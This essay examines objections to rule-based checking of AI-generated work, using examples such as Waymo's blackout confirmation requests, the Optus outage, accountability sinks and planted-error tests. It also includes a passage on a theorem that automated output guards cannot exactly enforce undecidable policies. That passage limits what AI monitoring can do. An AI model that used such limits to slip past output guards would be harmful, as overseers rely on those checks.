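Supporters of rule-based checking say they can decide what to check without estimating a failure rate. Critics reply that any such decision implies an estimate. Suppose a firm can pay $100 to check a claim, and the check would catch any false claim and so prevent a $10,000 loss. Paying saves money on average only if more than 1% of the firm's claims are false, so whether or not the firm pays, it is acting on an assumption about whether the rate is above 1%. The critics conclude that the firm should write its estimate down, so that colleagues can question it and correct it using a sample.

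The economist Milton Friedman held the general view behind this objection. In *Price Theory* (1976), he rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Strict maximin looks extreme on this view because a firm that would pay $9,900 to avoid a possible $10,000 loss acts as if at least 99% of its claims were false.

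In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) answers that a choice may imply a probability without giving anyone a reason to believe it. One of his examples is an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000. Someone who agrees to draw acts as if at least half the balls are blue, but we learn nothing about the urn from that decision.

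Choosing a neutral-looking failure rate doesn't help either. Under the principle of insufficient reason, people who know nothing about a probability treat every value as equally likely. A firm that applied this to failure rates from 0% to 100% would expect half its legal claims to be false and would check nearly everything. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

A better reply is that the firm only needs to know whether its rate of false claims is above or below the break-even rate. Sunstein uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people can put limits on a probability but cannot say where it falls between them. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever the true figure falls. For a lawyer who charges $100 and catches 80% of false claims, the break-even rate is 1.25%. Partners who are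 confident that between 2% and 30% of claims are false should pay for the check, even without a best guess.

A small sample is sometimes enough to justify checking. If 1.25% of claims were false, the chance of finding two or more false ones among 20 would be about 2.6%. Two failures in a planned sample of 20 are therefore good evidence that the check is worthwhile. It takes a far larger sample to justify stopping the check.

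This reply fails when the break-even rate lies inside the range. Partners who can say only that between 0.1% and 10% of claims are false have to decide which mistake they would rather make. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a checking rule involves no estimate. It also helps test rules. Suppose a specialist charges $40 to confirm that a source supports a recommendation, and an unsupported recommendation would cost the firm $1,000. If the specialist never misses a problem, a firm that always pays for this check acts as if more than 4% of its sources fail. If the partners find that figure absurd, they should drop the check or explain what other loss it prevents.

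### The costs of caution

Sunstein agrees that real uncertainty exists but objects to some of the precautions people base on it. The maximin rule compares options only by their worst outcomes. Avoiding the worst outcome may use up money, prevent large benefits or create new risks, so following maximin can easily make people worse off.

Sunstein imagines a society facing several possible catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown, and an equal number of less severe hazards whose probabilities are known, some as high as 90%. Removing any hazard is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends heavily on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left to prevent a serious harm that is almost certain to happen. A consulting firm would make the same mistake if it spent its whole checking budget on forged court rulings and ignored the misquotations it found every week.

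The firm's caution can also cost people outside it money. Suppose a report would persuade a government agency to stop issuing 1,000 wrongful $50 penalties a week to people on income support. If the firm holds the report back for two weeks until a lawyer is free, those people lose $100,000. The handoff rule, under which the firm removes an unresolved claim or delivers the report late, does not account for this loss.

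Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) judges the rule generally unsuitable for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under certain conditions. In the 2024 article, Sunstein also rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint assumes people have probabilities. Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what people lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. Where a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be unwise, Sunstein accepts strong precautions, even if some prove unnecessary.

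The handoff rules sort outputs by consequence, which addresses Sunstein's question about the worst outcome but not his question about what people lose. A firm could fix this by having the partner who decides whether to delay a report write down who would be harmed by the delay. The objection defeats strict maximin but still allows rules that account for what people lose through checking.

### Comparison with human error

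Another version of the complaint is that people judge AI against perfection when they should judge it against the workers it replaces. The robotaxi company Waymo makes this kind of comparison in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which cites more than 100 million driverless miles and "a record of improving road safety".

Suppose analysts working without AI get 3% of legal claims wrong, while an AI system gets 2% wrong. Suppose also that a rule requires a lawyer to check AI-written claims but not the analysts' own. The rule would protect clients only if the firm paid for the checks. A manager who is short of lawyers could comply by going back to unaided drafting. At 60 claims a month, clients would then receive an average of 1.8 false claims, compared with 1.2 if the firm had released the AI system's work unchecked.

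This comparison requires two failure rates, and the firm may not know either. The firm would need about 3,800 claims from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 3% at the usual 5% significance level. At 60 claims a month, collecting the AI system's claims alone would take more than five years.

People and AI systems can also have similar average failure rates but pose different risks. An analyst who misreads a ruling may spoil one report, while an AI system may repeat the same misreading for every firm that uses it. The official's comments on Deloitte's draft footnotes also suggest that checkers have more practice at spotting human errors than AI errors.

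The fair comparison is between an AI system with its checks and a person with theirs. The objection is valid against rules that single out AI without a reason. If a false legal claim would do the same damage whoever wrote it, the lawyer should check legal claims written by people as well as those written by AI. Staff would then have less reason to hide that AI wrote a passage.

### Checks that become paperwork

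The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Managers respond by producing records that auditors can inspect. Everyone then has evidence of checking, but the work may be no better and staff have less time to do it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power revisits criticisms about the mechanism that sustains these effects and looks for an answer in how audit trails form inside organisations.

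In 2018, safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for a similar build-up of procedures, documents and roles that are added in the name of safety but don't make the work safer. According to Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?*, a growing number of researchers and professionals accept that some safety practices may even reduce an organisation's capacity to prevent harm. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. This made activities easier to add than to remove, which helps explain the build-up.

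A small firm can get into this position quickly. Suppose that after each mistake it adds a ten-minute check to every report. Each new check may seem reasonable when the firm adds it, but at 20 reports a month it takes 200 minutes. After twelve mistakes, the added checks take 40 hours a month, as much time as the firm's lawyer needs for all 60 legal claims.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that US agencies have accumulated so many procedures for explaining and justifying decisions that government has become harder to understand. A recent revision of the limit for fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments, and they published a 200-page explanation.

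Hospital studies make this objection better supported than most of the others. Neither Ontario's surgical checklists nor nurses' required double-checks clearly benefited patients, although records showed staff complying with both more than 90% of the time.

Power gives part of the reply in a later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), which concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may add to it. The effect depends largely on whether someone can complete the record without doing the work. A lawyer can tick a box marked "quotation checked" in a second, but has to do at least some looking to enter the paragraph number and the results of a search for later rulings. Similarly, an analyst who recalculates a figure before seeing the original leaves evidence that is hard to produce without doing the calculation.

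People can still fake such records or have an AI tool fill them in, so the objection holds against any organisation that judges its rules by how many checks staff have completed. Rate-based checking has the same weakness, since an expert who hurries through 5,000 labels will produce a precise but unreliable failure rate.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

On 20 December 2025, one of Waymo's safety rules worsened traffic during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo says it set up these requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it first put the cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This outage affected nearly a third of the city. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies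 came late, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended rides at about 5.55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, so the rule failed for only some cars. But those cars blocked streets while the city was asking residents to stay at home.

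Requests for help can overwhelm the people answering them if many requests have the same cause. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and usually receive 60. If a blackout brings 900 an hour, 300 will be waiting after the first hour, and a new request will take half an hour to reach the front of the queue. A manager who looked only at normal days would think the team had ten times the staff it needed.

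Waymo kept the confirmation requests but changed when the cars make them. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars have more information and make fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. These changes deal with blackouts, but the next emergency may be different. Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly.

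Rule writers can't list every emergency, but they can decide what should happen when requests exceed checking capacity. Waiting is usually the safer choice for a consultant's report. But waiting is dangerous for a car in an intersection, so the car needs another fallback, such as parking away from traffic.

Extra caution can also do harm when people don't understand why a procedure works. In September 2025, an engineer upgrading a firewall for the Australian telecoms company Optus had doubts about the procedure and isolated the equipment as a precaution, but nobody had diverted its traffic. For almost 14 hours, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected areas failed. Three engineers had reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a commentary on the independent review.

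AI systems may be especially likely to apply a rule where it doesn't fit. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, point out that organisations write down what to do in normal cases, but experienced staff also remember cases where those rules failed. In one of their examples, a policy requires staff to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. A customer who only wants to know how much they'll be refunded may get angrier with every expression of sympathy. An employee who has dealt with such a customer will know this, but an AI system that has only the policy must guess.

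Li and Zhao also describe what can go wrong once someone knows about the exception. The AI system may have no way to tell which kind of customer it is dealing with, and the rules may not assign an employee to find out. After a failure, the organisation may ban the action that went wrong without asking what made this case different.

Li and Zhao's remedy is to compare a case where the rule worked with one where it failed, and look for the smallest difference that explains the result. Staff or the AI system must then check for that difference before acting. For example, the rule "Complex cases go to a human" becomes "escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined". The consulting firm could likewise compare two accurate quotations from court rulings, one that led to good advice and one that led to bad advice. If a higher court had overturned the second ruling, the lawyer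 should always check whether a ruling still stands. Li and Zhao present this as a method for others to test. The method depends on somebody noticing the first failure, so it reduces repeated mistakes more than new ones.

### What the result on output policies proves

Some critics suspect that no set of rules could separate good outputs from bad ones. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a precise result of this kind for automated checks. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads each prompt and output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

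For a language model that can produce any finite string of characters, they prove that:

- An exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always work out in a finite time whether a given string is forbidden.
- If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes the wrong decision on infinitely many strings, and any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted strings.

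To sketch the proof, suppose that an exact guard exists and we want to know whether a certain string is forbidden. We can run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces that string. The search must end, because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard the prompt and the string, and learn from its decision whether the string is forbidden. Together, the search and the guard form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard. Any guard for such a policy must be wrong on infinitely many strings, because a programmer could correct a finite list of errors and make the guard exact.

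An algorithm can always tell whether an output breaks a ban on particular phrases, but no algorithm can do so in every case for a ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic, or on exactly the programs that would take a harmful action when run.

Amer and colleagues set out the theorem's limits. It gives no minimum for the average failure rate, because the guard's mistakes may fall on strings that the model almost never produces. It also doesn't apply to a model with a fixed limit on output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, though finding it may be impractical. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect checker for a 50-page report. It also doesn't cover a person's judgement, since the guards in the proof are programs.

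A program can also enforce some rules exactly by monitoring actions instead of judging text. The program must be able to see and stop every action, and someone must have specified the forbidden actions in advance. For example, a bank can block every payment above a fixed limit, but it can't be as certain whether an AI system's reasons for a payment are misleading.

For requirements about meaning or effects, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of adversary the system must withstand. Supporters of fixed rules should take this recommendation seriously, because it reintroduces measurement for the outputs that are hardest to specify. Amer and colleagues also warn that blocking more is not always safer, since a guard might harm people by withholding a warning that would have revealed a danger.

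### Accountability sinks

A rule that fits most cases may still leave nobody accountable for the rest. The economist Dan Davies calls this an "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The publisher defines the term as a system that delegates decisions to a complex rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake (Progressive Geographies, *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine*, 2024). One of Davies's examples, mentioned in a review by The Irish Times (2025), is the shredding of squirrels at Schiphol airport, where staff were following a procedure for animals that arrived without the right papers.

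Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes the principle behind Davies's argument, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. Applied to checking rules, the argument runs as follows:

1. A checker who must follow a fixed rule cannot change the decision in a particular case.
2. The author of the rule could change it, but never saw that case.
3. If following the rule causes harm, neither of them can fully answer for the decision.

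Suppose a firm requires its lawyer only to compare quotations with the court's text. The lawyer does so and the manager confirms it, but a higher court has overturned the quoted ruling, and the client loses money. The partner who wrote the rule has since left the firm. Everyone involved can accurately describe the procedure to the client, but none of them decided that the advice was good enough.

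This can happen even between two people. 250bpm's *Accountability Sinks* describes a couple who take weekly turns washing the dishes to avoid arguments. When one falls ill during their week, the dishes pile up because the other doesn't feel responsible for them.

In Back of Mind's *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies writes that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others arise because a large organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale. Davies discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for which one can blame the engineers who ignored warnings about its rubber seals, poor communication between the manufacturer and NASA, NASA's launch policy, or the competition for funding that encouraged a tight schedule. All of these explanations can be true together.

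The reply to the objection uses Davies's own principle. If a named person can change or suspend a rule, that person can answer for leaving it in place, including in cases they never saw. If the checker can refuse to release an output and a partner can overrule the refusal, both can also change the result. Informal judgement may leave even less to examine afterwards, since nobody may remember who checked what. The objection therefore holds against rules that have no owner or allow no exceptions, but not against every fixed rule.

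Naming an owner for a rule is not enough, however, because a manager who needs approval from three committees to suspend a rule has little power over it. Rules can also shift blame onto the person who carried them out. The Optus review attributed the outage partly to a "lack of disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer had carried out a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed. The engineer risked becoming a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a fault that others had also missed.

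### Planted errors, expiry dates and override records

A firm can plant errors to compare two checkers, and doing so also helps answer several of these objections. Five obvious errors are enough to expose a checker who signs without looking, because a lawyer who caught 80% of such errors would miss all five only about three times in 10,000. The firm can therefore test whether a check has become a formality without relying on paperwork.

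The results also make the hidden estimate more explicit. Suppose a lawyer catches 15 of 20 planted errors. At 95% confidence, the lawyer's true catch rate is between about 51% and 91%. If a check costs $100 and a false claim costs $10,000, the break-even failure rate is then between about 1.1% and 2%. In many cases, even this rough estimate of the lawyer's skill is enough for the firm to decide whether to run the check.

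The evidence that planted errors reveal weaknesses in checking is stronger than the evidence that they fix them. Litvak's experiment with psychology papers showed that the AI reviewers were all weak at spotting omissions, which would have been hard to see from their reports alone. It doesn't show that people check more carefully when they expect planted errors. A firm can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that checkers will catch kinds it didn't foresee.

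Checks tend to accumulate, and expiry dates can limit this. A rule lapses unless its owner renews it and explains what it has caught, what burden it imposes and who would be harmed without it. Waymo set up its confirmation requests during its early service, and after the power cut it announced that it was refining them to match its current scale. This is evidence that a rule can stay in place after the conditions it was written for have changed, which is why an expiry date might help. It doesn't prove that a review would have revealed the problem in time.

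Renewal can itself become paperwork. In the same filing, Waymo argues that certain exemptions from the commission's rules should not need annual renewal unless the company's service has materially changed. Caputo proposes a similar trigger for US government agencies, which would have to follow a new procedure when a change to an AI model was large enough to amount to a rule change. An organisation could review each rule on a fixed date, or earlier if the model, the tasks or the volume of work changes. Volume matters because a larger fleet can overload the people who answer the cars' requests, even if the software stays the same.

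The owner could easily drop a rule against a rare disaster by mistake. Suppose one legal claim in 10,000 contains an error that could bankrupt the firm. At 720 claims a year, there is a 93% chance that no such error will appear before an annual review, and an owner who counted only real errors would probably let the rule lapse. The firm should instead plant errors to test whether the check works, and decide whether to keep the rule based on the possible consequences of an error.

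Recording overrides helps when a rule doesn't fit. The handoff rules already require a partner to write down the reasons for overruling a checker. Suppose partners overrule 30 of 100 refusals in a year, and a later review finds that 27 of those 30 claims were sound. The standard is probably too strict for that kind of claim, and its owner now has cases to use in improving it. A client harmed by one of the other three claims could also find out who released it and why.

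Li and Zhao warn that permanent records linking failures to named people can make staff less candid, and so destroy the knowledge the organisation hoped to collect. Their warning draws on earlier research into why employees stay silent about problems, not on a trial of override records for AI. A firm might keep names on decisions to release an output, where someone has to be accountable, and collect reports of near misses without names. It should also be suspicious if it never records an override. Partners may agree with every refusal, but they may also be persuading checkers to withdraw objections before anyone writes them down.
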